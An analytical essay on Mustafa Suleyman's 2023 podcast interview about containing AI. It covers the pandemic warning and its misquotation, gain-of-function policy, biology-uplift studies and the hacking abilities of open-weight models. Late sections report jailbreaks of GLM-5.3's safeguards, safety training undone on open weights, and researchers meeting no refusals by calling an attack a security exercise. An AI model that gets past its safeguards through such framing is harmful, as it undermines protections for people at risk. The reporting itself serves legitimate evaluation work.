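# Mustafa Suleyman's 2023 Diary of a CEO interview on The Coming Wave

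## The interview and its argument that AI must be contained

On 4 September 2023, Steven Bartlett, a British entrepreneur who hosts the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, released an interview of about an hour and three-quarters with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Suleyman's book *The Coming Wave*, written with the writer and publisher Michael Bhaskar, came out the next day. In both, Suleyman argues that people must find a way to "contain" AI and synthetic biology (designing new organisms and redesigning existing ones), even though history suggests that they can't.

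Suleyman was 39 at the time of the interview. He had dropped out of Oxford to help start a non-profit telephone counselling service, and in 2010 he founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg to reproduce human intelligence in software. Google bought the company in 2014. According to the show's episode page, The Diary Of CEO's *Google DeepMind Co-founder* (2023), he then headed DeepMind's applied AI work, moved to Google in 2019, and left in 2022 to co-found a startup, Inflection AI. His partners there were Reid Hoffman and Karén Simonyan, as Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* reported that same week, and their product was Pi, a chatbot they promoted as a kind and supportive companion. Bartlett pressed Suleyman on calling for containment while running a company that built large AI models.

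The transcription company Fireflies.ai posted a machine-made transcript of the conversation, *AI is becoming more dangerous*. It has errors, including a few lines attributed to the wrong speaker, but the exchanges on containment are clear enough, with one important exception.

### How the argument runs

In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman and Bhaskar define containment as the ability to "monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". Suleyman told Bartlett more bluntly that containment sometimes means saying no.

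The argument begins with Suleyman and Bhaskar's generalisation that almost every basic technology, from ploughs to photography to aeroplanes, "gets cheaper and easier to use, and ultimately it proliferates". In the interview, Suleyman gave DNA sequencing and AI models as examples. Reading a genome now costs a millionth of what the first one cost around 2000, and free copies of AI models that had been cutting-edge three years earlier were already circulating on the web. This doesn't have to be planned, because people find ways to make useful things cheaper, and more people then get them.

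Suleyman argues that AI is harder to contain than other technologies because it is "omni-use", meaning that the same core technology serves a very large number of purposes, good and bad. In his example, a system that identifies a tumour in a chest X-ray uses the same core technology as one that identifies a target for an air strike. A government that wants its hospitals to have the first can't easily stop anyone from building the second. Because almost everyone has a use for such a technology, companies and states will all pursue it, much as they once seized land and oil. Omni-use is one of four features that, for Suleyman and Bhaskar, make this wave of technology hard to contain. The others are asymmetry (a small group can have a very large effect), hyper-evolution (very fast improvement) and autonomy.

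Bartlett put it to Suleyman that no society had ever really managed to ban a technology. Suleyman partly agreed, but pointed out that governments had banned CFCs, the gases that were making a hole in the ozone layer, along with chemical and biological weapons and lasers that blind people. He thought such bans had worked largely where a cheaper or equally effective substitute was available, and he saw AI as a different case. His explanation fits CFCs better than it fits the weapons, unless ordinary bombs and bullets count as the substitute, which he didn't discuss. If states gave up some weapons for other reasons, such as revulsion or fear of retaliation, then the lack of a substitute for AI is less decisive than he made it sound.

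Together, these points make containment look impossible, and the book's opening chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible". But Suleyman did not want the world to do without the technology. He told Bartlett that over the next fifty years people will have to desalinate water, grow food far more cheaply and adapt to climate change, and that he knew of very few proposals for doing so without machines that help with the science. Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that catastrophe could come from the new technologies or from their absence, and they call this the dilemma. Suleyman concluded from it that containment "must be possible", a line he repeated throughout the interview.

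Until somebody works out how to contain AI, Suleyman wanted to apply the precautionary principle, which means holding a technology back until there is good reason to think it safe. He said those closest to the work could see AI getting out of control in five or ten years, so it was better to give up some of the benefits for now. Small developers who struggled with the rules would be angry, he said, and would have to "deal with it". He overstated how unprecedented such advance caution would be when he said that "no other technology has done that". Drug regulators ask for trials before a medicine goes on sale, and he himself told Axios that today's very safe aircraft were a success for containment, thanks to an extremely strict licensing regime.

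His own industry was also a doubtful example of the principle. He told Axios that AI leaders had "genuinely tried to adopt" it, and pointed to the public benefit corporations they had set up, which have a legal duty to weigh the public good against profit. Yet the industry had hardly gone slowly. By the figures he gave Bartlett, the computation used to build a leading model had grown about tenfold every year for a decade. Inflection's largest language model took 10 billion million billion operations, five billion times as many as the 2 million billion used for DeepMind's Atari-playing system of 2013.

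He also attributed people's resistance to this argument to what he called the "pessimism aversion trap", in which people recoil from a frightening conclusion and tell themselves that things will turn out fine, as when they say that new technology has always created new jobs. He thought the habit was strongest in elite circles and came more from a fear of pessimism than from a need for optimism. This is plausible as psychology, but it doesn't help distinguish people who reject a gloomy forecast out of fear from those who have a good reason to reject it.

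### The 2050 exchange

About 20 minutes into the interview, Bartlett asked what the world would look like in 30 years if states failed to contain AI. Suleyman said AI would "feel largely like another human", at least in the digital world. When Bartlett specified that he meant 2050, Suleyman said there would definitely be robots by then, and "new biological beings as well", because biology was on the same path that hardware and software had followed. A few minutes later, he said that looking out to 2050 made him grimace because AI "really does feel like a new species", and that people had to bring it under control if they were to remain the dominant species on the planet.

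The phrase "new biological beings" sounds stranger than what Suleyman described. When Bartlett asked him to explain it, he talked first about editing DNA so that fruit keeps longer or meat has more protein, and then about the danger of engineered pathogens. The robots were humanoid machines that would be "pretty good" at many physical tasks, and he expected those over the next 30 years in any case.

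The time spans Suleyman himself chose were 30 to 50 years for the whole struggle over containment and the spread of technology, and 20 years to invent a global institution with the power to slow things down. He never said that the world had to contain AI by 2050, or that it would. Some of his timelines are hard to reconcile. He warned that AI could get out of control in five or ten years, but later said that he saw no existential harm "in the next decade or two" and that he struggled with the 30-year view. Perhaps he meant that smaller losses of control would come first, though he didn't say so.

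Bartlett then imagined the two of them meeting again in 30 years and asked whether containment would have succeeded. "I think we have to be," Suleyman said. "I can't even think that we're not."

### From "must" to "can"

The argument is weakest in that reply. Saying that containment must be possible only states a need, and a need can go unmet, as when a patient needs a drug that nobody has invented. When Bartlett asked why it must be possible, Suleyman gave two reasons at different points. One was that otherwise the technology "contains us". The other was that the alternative is to join the transhumanists, who he said believe that humans will one day move beyond their biological bodies, and to accept that as inevitable. Both are strong reasons to want containment, but they have no bearing on whether it can be done.

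Suleyman gave different answers about the chances of success. Some 18 minutes in, he described the problem of how to stop something so useful, and Bartlett asked whether people would manage it. "I do think we will," he said, because nation states still hold the power to tax and to use force, and can update themselves. At about an hour and 24 minutes he said that "the odds are low" (the automatic transcript has "ODs"). He had been complaining that governments failed to shut down gain-of-function research (experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties) after the Covid pandemic, and hoping that such moments would teach people how to handle other technologies. He could have meant the odds of closing that research, of learning the lesson, or of containing AI. Three minutes later, Bartlett said he couldn't believe that someone so well informed thought containment possible. Suleyman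 answered, "I didn't say it is possible. I said it must be."

That accurately describes his slogan but not the interview, because someone who thinks people will contain AI also thinks they can.

His evidence was similarly inconsistent. Bartlett compared containing superhuman AI to walking a Rottweiler a thousand times his size. Suleyman replied that humanity had already contained Rottweilers, and "gorillas and tigers and crocodiles and pandemic pathogens and nuclear weapons". But a quarter of an hour earlier he had said of containment that "we've never done it before", and half an hour later he cited the possibility of a laboratory leak as proof that people cannot contain biology. His best example is nuclear weapons, which he noted only nine states have and three countries gave up under a mix of threats and rewards. Bartlett objected that uranium, unlike AI, cannot be kept in a shed, and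 Suleyman conceded that it cannot be downloaded either.

Suleyman uses "containment" in different senses. He and Bhaskar list aeroplanes among the technologies that spread widely, yet he also gave them to Axios as the success story for containment. Both can be true only if containing a technology includes letting everybody have it under strict rules. With Bartlett he often meant something much more demanding, such as cutting the number of actors with access to the most dangerous AI "to an absolute minimum". At another point he included the design of AIs that want to interact with people in the challenge. Widely available technologies have been put under strict rules many times, but access has hardly ever been restricted to so few actors, so whether containment "is possible" depends a good deal on which sense he means. A review on GreaterWrong, a site that carries posts from the forum LessWrong,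 makes a similar complaint about *The Coming Wave*. The reviewer could only guess what Suleyman meant by containment from the measures he recommended, and found plenty on why it is hard in general but little on whether some rules would be easier to enforce than others.

Bartlett said he looks at incentives to predict how people will behave, and his main objection was that every one he could see worked against containment: money, national advantage, and scientists' wish to be first, which Suleyman's own book describes. He had already imagined himself as Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, with an election coming and a chance at a share of an industry that some forecasts put at $15 trillion. A leader in that position would pay lip service to safety and chase the growth. Suleyman didn't dispute any of this. "Short termism is everywhere," he said, and no institution had the job of thinking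 about the next 20 years. He wanted one, a sort of UN Security Council combined with the World Trade Organization, that could "introduce friction when necessary".

Suleyman knew of two things that had led rival states to compromise on the scale containment would require. One was catastrophe, as after the Second World War. The other was mutually assured destruction, where each side knows that to attack is suicide. When Bartlett suggested that containment would have to wait for a tragedy, Suleyman added the threat of mutual destruction as a second route and pleaded with people not to wait. He was asking them to act against the incentives without identifying a force that would overcome those incentives. By the end he was saying "I agree with you" and calling containment the thing "we have to be working on".

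His own company was part of the same pattern. When asked why he had built an AI company despite his fears, he said that the best way to show how to make safe AI was to experiment at the frontier, and that critics who stand back give up the chance to shape the outcome. That may be right, but someone who simply wanted to work at the frontier could give the same answer, and so could each of his competitors.

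Suleyman's "must" can be read more charitably as an exhortation. He described the race between states as a "self fulfilling prophecy", in which each side builds the dangerous technology because it expects the other to. If he is right, a widespread belief that containment is hopeless helps to make it hopeless, and someone who insists in public that it must be possible is trying to change that expectation. He said as much when he told Bartlett that he had written the book "to say, prove that I'm wrong". Even on this reading, the slogan gives listeners no estimate of how likely containment is.

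### What reviewers made of it

The book goes further than the interview and ends with ten steps toward containment: safety research, audits, choke points in the chip supply, critics who build things themselves, companies with purposes beyond profit, more capable governments, international treaties, a culture of responsibility among developers, public movements, and coherence among all of these. Reviewers mostly accepted the book's account of the danger but disagreed about its proposed remedy.

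Mitcham and Fuchs, in *AI's Wave* (2024), estimate that three-quarters of the book is spent showing that containment is not possible, and they find many of the proposals that follow "deeply naive and unrealistic". Their best example is Suleyman's call for an Apollo programme on AI safety. They borrow the economist Richard Nelson's distinction between putting a man on the moon and lifting people out of poverty. The moon landing was very hard, but everyone could agree on what would count as success. They think an international AI safety programme would be more like the poverty problem. They also ask whether Suleyman shows the pessimism aversion he warns against, since he makes the case for despair and then declines to accept it. The question is fair, and his remark "I can't even think that we're not" gives it some support.

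Reviewing *The Coming Wave* for Air University Press, Captain Brad Worley of the US Air Force argued that Suleyman undercuts his own appeal for containment by showing how often it has failed, as when the Ottoman Empire tried to hold back the printing press. Worley thought most of the ten steps were "largely unattainable" because of their cost and the bureaucracy they would need, though he valued them as a start to the discussion. He also thought the book overstated the threat. Noah Giansiracusa was more favorable in The Washington Post, calling the framing "quite reasonable and helpful" and the practical suggestions "remarkably broad and balanced". His praise does not quite contradict Worley's criticism, which was about whether the steps could be achieved.

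In *The Coming Wave*, their review for the American military journal Joint Force Quarterly, Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025) agree with Suleyman about the problem but object to his reliance on the nation state. They argue that if nearly anyone will eventually be able to use what China or the United States invents, no state can expect to contain it alone, and states that think only as states will keep competing. Containment would then require governments to give up some sovereignty. This objection counts against the hopeful answer Suleyman gave Bartlett early in the interview, which relied entirely on the nation state. An hour later, he made a similar argument, saying that no amount of good regulation in Britain, Europe or the United States would be enough while the great powers talked about each other as enemies.

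## The engineered-pandemic warning and the headlines it made

Suleyman gave the warning that made the headlines when Bartlett asked what editing DNA might lead to. According to the transcript, *AI is becoming more dangerous*, Suleyman said the "darkest scenario" was that people would experiment with engineered pathogens that "might end up accidentally or intentionally being more transmissible", or more lethal. Bartlett suggested "like a pandemic", and Suleyman agreed.

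Suleyman then turned to AI. He said that nobody can order a deadly microbe over the internet and experiment with it freely, and that the best AI tools would need similar restrictions because "in a few years time" they would be able to create new pandemic pathogens. He wanted to limit access to computing power, the software that runs AI models, the cloud services through which outsiders use them, and some biological substances. He accepted that these limits would also burden small developers with good intentions.

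The scenario combines two dangers, an accident in a laboratory doing legitimate work and a deliberate attack, which need different remedies. Restricting access to AI would do little to prevent the accident, since qualified researchers would presumably keep their access, and an attacker working somewhere else would be little affected by better laboratory safety. Suleyman treated both as reasons for containment and didn't say which worried him more.

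He later said that he saw no existential harm in the next decade or two. This is compatible with the pandemic warning, since a pandemic could kill millions of people without threatening human survival. But he never drew this distinction, and people who heard only one of the remarks would get very different ideas of how urgent he thought the problem was, depending on which one they heard.

### The headlines and the disputed quotation

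The pandemic passage lasts less than three minutes, but The Diary Of A CEO put it in the episode's title: "AI Could Release A Deadly Virus - It's Getting More Threatening!" In the interview, however, Suleyman describes people making the virus with AI's help.

The New York Post had published a story by 6 September 2023, when the Lifeboat Foundation's website reposted its opening paragraphs as *Ex-Google executive fears AI will be used to create ‘more lethal pandemics’*. The quotation in that title combines words from two phrases. Suleyman said "more lethal" about pathogens and then "like a pandemic", repeating Bartlett.

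A bigger problem appears in Al-Sibai's *Former Google Exec Warns AI Could Create a Deadly Plague*, published by the technology site Futurism, and in The Independent's *AI can help generate synthetic viruses and spark pandemics*. Both quote Suleyman as saying "We can't let just anyone have access to them", followed by a sentence about limiting who can use AI software. Neither sentence is in the transcript. He made the same points there in other words, and in the same order:

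| In the transcript | As Futurism quoted him |
|---|---|
| "we really are experimenting with dangerous materials" | "We are working with dangerous things" |
| "we have to restrict access to those things" | "We can't let just anyone have access to them" |
| "the software that runs the models, to the cloud environments" | "the AI software, the cloud systems" |
| "restricting access to some of the substances" | "even some of the biological materials" |

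Most likely, somebody paraphrased the passage and the paraphrase later ended up in quotation marks. The transcript has errors, but not the kind that would replace whole sentences with different ones. The Independent also printed Suleyman's actual sentence about restricting substances right after the paraphrase of it, so he seems to make the point twice.

It is unclear who wrote the paraphrase. Neither Futurism nor The Independent gives a source for it other than the podcast, and it isn't in the opening of the New York Post's story. Either outlet could have taken it from the other, or both could have found it elsewhere. The paraphrase is a fair summary of what Suleyman said, except that it omits computing power, the first item on his list.

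Al-Sibai's additions distort the interview more than the quotation does. She wrote that there was little to stop anybody from engineering a virus worse than any yet seen, but Suleyman was talking about what AI tools would be able to do in a few years. She also compared his containment strategy to NATO's for nuclear weapons, but the example he gave Bartlett was the non-proliferation treaty. Other outlets then copied Futurism. Ivancheskul's *AI could create deadly virus* (2023), on the Ukrainian site Obozrevatel, changed "darkest scenario" to "worst-case scenario" and "transmissible" to "infectious" but kept the quotation marks.

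### The case for ending gain-of-function research

The press paid less attention to Suleyman's complaint, about an hour and 22 minutes into the interview, that governments had not shut down gain-of-function research. He told Bartlett that it didn't matter whether COVID-19 had come from a laboratory in Wuhan, because the mere possibility should have made everybody agree at once to stop. He added that foot-and-mouth disease had escaped from a British laboratory in the 1990s and that this had changed nothing because it "only killed a bunch of cattle". He probably had in mind the 2007 escape from the Pirbright site in Surrey.

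He was right that the argument doesn't depend on where COVID-19 came from. If an experiment could start a pandemic, even a small chance of a leak may be too much. But whether it is too much also depends on the experiment's benefits, which he didn't mention. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research* explains that scientists alter pathogens to help predict how viruses will evolve, design vaccines and prepare countermeasures. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that prohibiting such work is also risky and that the government should pay for safer facilities and better training. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), infectious disease experts similarly warned that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for the next outbreak. The disagreement is largely about whether the dangerous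 experiments yield knowledge that safer ones can't, and the possibility of leaks doesn't settle that.

The United States has since moved a long way towards Suleyman's position. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order suspending federally funded work that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function research". On 20 July 2026 the White House approved a permanent policy. The director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, described it in NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) as the first explicit prohibition.

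Under the United States Government (2026) policy, an experiment loses federal funding if it meets two conditions. It must be meant to produce, or run a substantial risk of producing, any of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent spread more easily or resist treatment. It must also be work that "could result in significant negative societal consequences". Work that only might produce one of the seven outcomes goes to an independent review body, which should answer within 90 days where practicable. Scientists who fail to recognise and report banned work can lose their grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years.

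The second part of the test is hard to apply because the policy gives no threshold for "significant", and a footnote tells readers to weigh possible medical benefits against the harm. Scientists must therefore judge the consequences of an experiment before they have done it. The Chinese news site Huxiu, in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reported that even Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, thought the policy could prove either too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to scare researchers away from infectious disease altogether. Some evidence already supports the worry about overreach. About half of the 40 projects that the government paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and all 40 remain paused under the new policy.

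CIDRAP and Infection Control Today both gave mid-November 2026 as the starting date. Agencies have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to publish their guidance under the policy. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the guidance and the review body are in place. The policy covers only federally funded research, and stopping privately funded work would take a new law.

If Suleyman's "the odds are low" referred to governments closing down this research, he was too pessimistic about the US government. But the policy covers only part of what he asked for. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless a country or institution on a list of concern takes part. The White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor AI developments. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI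 dangers* (2026) contrasts this choice with a ban on funding.

### What AI has changed so far

Making a dangerous pathogen requires knowledge, practical laboratory skill, and access to materials and equipment. Suleyman did not separate these in his forecast, and the evidence differs greatly among them.

AI has clearly changed access to knowledge. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to the AI evaluation group METR (2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether beginners can get such knowledge out of a model, using biology tasks done on a computer. Novices with AI models outperformed novices with only the internet, and even experts, despite the models' safeguards.

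The best evidence on AI uplift in laboratory work comes from a randomised trial by the research group Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Uplift means how much AI improves a person's performance compared with other available help. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt five tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus. All of them could search the internet, and half could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

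AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and over the eight weeks the AI users came to see the help they were getting as less useful.

Only nine people finished, though, so the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and usually got further before failing. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have helped a little or not at all, but the models of mid-2025 almost certainly didn't turn novices into competent virologists.

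In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and chat records and found that bad advice caused much of the trouble. Many people had taken the result as a sign that the real barrier was practical skill, which nobody can pick up from text. For one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials. But many of them had also asked for wrong ones, and only 29 went on to use a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

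Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly worded questions better. A repeat of the trial would probably find more uplift, but this is still a prediction, because the researchers compared the models' advice and did not test new beginners in a laboratory with the newer models. Better advice would help only with failures caused by bad advice, and more than half of those who started correctly still failed.

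Neither study measured access to materials, so neither provides evidence that AI has made them easier to obtain. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of reagents, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. That obstacle may be one reason the forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected risk to rise more slowly than skill. They thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

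The trials also leave out some of the people Suleyman was talking about. His scenario covered anyone who experiments with pathogens, by accident or design, including trained scientists, who already have the skill and often the laboratory. Better knowledge could matter more for them than it did for Active Site's undergraduates. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used its chatbot Claude for worrying biological research, as the physician Céline Gounder describes in *Anthropic report* (2026). Five cases are weak evidence of how common this is, but a study of beginners would have missed all of them.

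Recent official assessments are also mixed. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, warned on 13 October 2026 that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports his warning alongside tests by the UK AI Security Institute, in which models had improved at answering biology questions but still struggled to complete a design task from start to finish. Eleven days after McCallum's speech, the British government announced a laboratory that will use AI to defend against biological threats, backed by up to £300 million of public funding and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

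Broader estimates of the danger are higher but harder to interpret. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a survey of 272 researchers, who put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and other mass harm by 2030 at 12%, even with efforts to reduce the risk. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, so an attack that killed nobody could qualify, and the 12% can't be read as the chance of an engineered pandemic.

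More than three years after the interview, Suleyman's forecast has partly come true. AI models now have much of the knowledge he was worried about, but there is no public evidence that one can create a pandemic pathogen, or that a beginner could do so with its help. His timeframe of "a few years" is too vague to say that he has missed his deadline. Testing is also moving closer to what he described. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's newest model had to carry out simulated laboratory work on its own, using harmless organisms. If models learn to direct real laboratory machines, a beginner's lack of laboratory skill will be less of an obstacle.

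AI companies have adopted a milder version of the restrictions he proposed. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra filters meant to stop it from helping with biological and similar weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not established that it was. This reasoning is close to the precautionary principle as Suleyman described it. OpenAI did much the same two months later with ChatGPT agent. Some biosecurity specialists want restrictions to start earlier, with the data used to train models. Jaime Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes growing support for "managed access" to the most dangerous biological data, which would limit who could train a model on it while still letting legitimate researchers use it.

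These measures depend heavily on the companies' own choices. Anthropic blocked the five cases it reported in September, but Gounder points out that no law required it to.

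## The spread of AI models, the arms race and the controls he proposed

Anthropic could block those scientists because they were using Claude through a service the company controls. Nobody can block people who run their own copy of a model, and Suleyman expected more and more powerful models to be copied and run this way. He told Bartlett that one trend was concentrating AI in a few companies while another was spreading it to everybody else.

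### Two trends in opposite directions

Suleyman measured the growth of the leading models by compute, the total number of calculations that go into training a model. By his figures, Inflection's largest model used 5 billion times the compute of DeepMind's Atari-playing system of ten years earlier, so compute grew by an average factor of about 9.3 a year. The "ten x every single year" in the transcript, *AI is becoming more dangerous*, was therefore a fair rounding. At that rate, compute doubled every four months or slightly less.

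His starting point probably makes the growth look faster than it was, because the Atari system was a research project that learned simple video games, while the Inflection model was a company's flagship. If the largest training run of 2013 used a hundred times as much compute as the Atari system, the rate for leading models drops to about 5.9 times a year, which is still very fast. In an interview around the same time with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Suleyman extended the trend and said companies would be training models a thousand times larger within three years.

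The most advanced AI models cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so only a few companies could build them, which by itself would make containment easier. But models become cheaper over time. Suleyman said GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, was now free. The free version was 60 to 70 times smaller than the original and so cheaper to run.

Bartlett suggested that a kid in Russia could download something "incredibly harmful" in his bedroom. Suleyman agreed that this would be possible "at some point in the next five years", meaning by September 2028.

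He was much less worried about the free models of 2023. He told 80,000 Hours that Llama 2, which Meta had just released for free, had not materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, and that it was good to have such models available. He was concerned about models two to four orders of magnitude larger, and had warned of "naive open source" in 20 years' time. But by his own arithmetic, if compute grows tenfold a year, models would reach that size in two to four years, which fits the five years he gave Bartlett better than the 20.

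### What anyone can download in 2026

An open-weight model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download, run and alter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far these models trail closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, and a closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap was 177 days for the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software, puts the lag at about four months.

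The gap has not closed steadily. Raschka found that one open-weight model released in 2024 was only 71 days behind. The true gap may also be wider than these figures, because companies keep some of their best models private.

Three months is far less than the three years in Suleyman's GPT-3 example, but he was talking about a small copy that is cheap to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly 3 trillion parameters, which take up more than a terabyte of memory even when heavily compressed, so it won't run on an ordinary home computer. Somebody in a bedroom can still rent the hardware or pay a company that hosts such a model.

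Most recent tests of open-weight models for dangerous abilities have been about hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set models 70 hacking tasks and had them attack simulated networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on the tasks and one from nearly seven months earlier on the networks. The lag through most of 2025 had been six to ten months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also put GLM-5.2 about four months behind on hacking, and about six months behind overall.

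It isn't clear that the gap is still narrowing. Two closed models made an unusually large jump in April 2026, and AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would match it. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The two groups used different tests, so the difference between their figures may not mean much.

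The two government institutes also jointly tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which they estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack once in ten tries. This result shows real ability, but the network had no active defenders, and its designers had deliberately made the attack possible to complete.

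GLM-5.3 has since done better in harder tests. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found the model could complete 3 of 13 complex attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an openly available model. At Epoch AI, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) came closer to real conditions in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* by giving GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each new version of the Firefox browser came out. The model built a working attack on all six versions they tried, using about $1,000 of compute for each. These attacks could have stolen files from anyone who visited the attacker's web page.

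Suleyman's forecast has therefore largely come true for hacking, almost two years early. However, skilled researchers spent more than $100,000 developing and setting up the Firefox experiment, and a similar effort against Google Chrome failed, so not just any teenager could do this on a whim yet. The theft of files is also far less serious than the global destabilisation he feared. His forecast remains unresolved for biological weapons, where the evidence that AI helps beginners is much weaker.

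Suleyman was wrong about safeguards, or at least too hopeful. He told 80,000 Hours that removing the safety training from an open model was "pretty hard" and took significant expertise. AISI reports that anyone with the weights can often undo such training easily. Attackers may not need to undo it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, but Ament and colleagues also met no refusals after describing their attack as a security exercise.

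Suleyman's other idea was to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so there would be less for anyone to recover. That may work better, though he wasn't certain.

The Chinese companies have taken some precautions. Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot went further and limited the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports. But a company that finds a problem after publishing the weights can't recall them, because people will already have copies on their own machines.

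Suleyman wanted governments to oversee open models before this happened. He admitted to 80,000 Hours that he had a conflict of interest because he had raised a lot of money for a closed model, and he accepted a critic's comparison of the task to stopping rain with your hands. According to Mozilla, Washington considered a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it. There are good reasons for that choice, since open models let people keep their data private and some safety research depends on access to the weights.

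### The race condition and the nuclear comparison

Even a government that wanted to restrict its own companies would worry about other countries' companies. Bartlett raised this problem with Suleyman, using the example of a virus designed by AI as a weapon. America would want one in case Russia got out of hand, Russia would want one in case America did, and a cautious country would fall behind. Suleyman called this self-fulfilling race the "race condition". He thought the reasoning "can't be right", because America and China have a shared interest in people's health and well-being.

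Whether he is right depends on what each side wants most. If both would prefer that nobody had the weapon, and would build it only for fear of being the one without it, inspections and reassurance can stop the race. Game theorists call this an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would rather have the weapon whatever the other does, so reassurance alone can't stop the race. A race to build a lethal virus is plausibly an assurance game, since the virus could also infect the country that released it. AI in general looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, and Suleyman's own account supports this, since he expected every company and state to pursue it.

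He cited the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which he called "reasonably successful", as evidence that states can hold back. He pointed to the small number of nuclear states and said that small groups had tried to get the weapons and largely failed. He also said that three countries had given up their weapons, but didn't name them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory, and South Africa dismantled its own, which would make four.

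Suleyman conceded that nobody can download uranium, and this is the difference that most weakens the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Inspectors can look for enrichment plants and count fuel, but a model's weights are a file that can be copied. The comparison works better for training, which requires a very large number of specialised chips. Even there, it supports only limited containment. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has helped keep the number of nuclear states down, but the existing ones still have their weapons, and their equivalents in AI would be the countries that are racing to develop it.

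Suleyman's claim that only catastrophe or mutually assured destruction had ever produced "extreme compromise and consensus" is too strong as a general rule. Governments agreed to phase out CFCs, his own example from earlier in the interview, without a world war or a threat of mutual destruction. He might say that phasing out CFCs wasn't an extreme compromise.

Bartlett also pointed out that deterrence had worked among very few parties, whereas many more would have powerful AI. Suleyman replied that this wasn't inevitable, because containment aimed to keep the number to a minimum. But this makes the argument circular, because deterrence was supposed to bring about the agreement to contain AI, yet it needs AI to be contained already. Deterrence also requires each side to know who attacked it, which may be hard when the attacker is a small group using a downloaded model.

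### Choke points

His most concrete proposal is to use choke points, places in a supply chain where a government can restrict access. His examples to Bartlett were the physical cables that carry internet traffic, which governments can monitor and cut off, and the advanced chips that large models need. He told Axios that the US could also apply the thinking behind its export controls on China at home, to limit who develops the most powerful AI.

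Cables are a weak choke point for open-weight models, since controlling them doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded. Controlling chips is more promising, but may work only for a while. When Suleyman mentioned that Inflection's computer had cost about $1.3 billion, Bartlett said that in a couple of years it would cost as much as an iPhone. Suleyman replied that this was the problem, and that everyone was going to have it.

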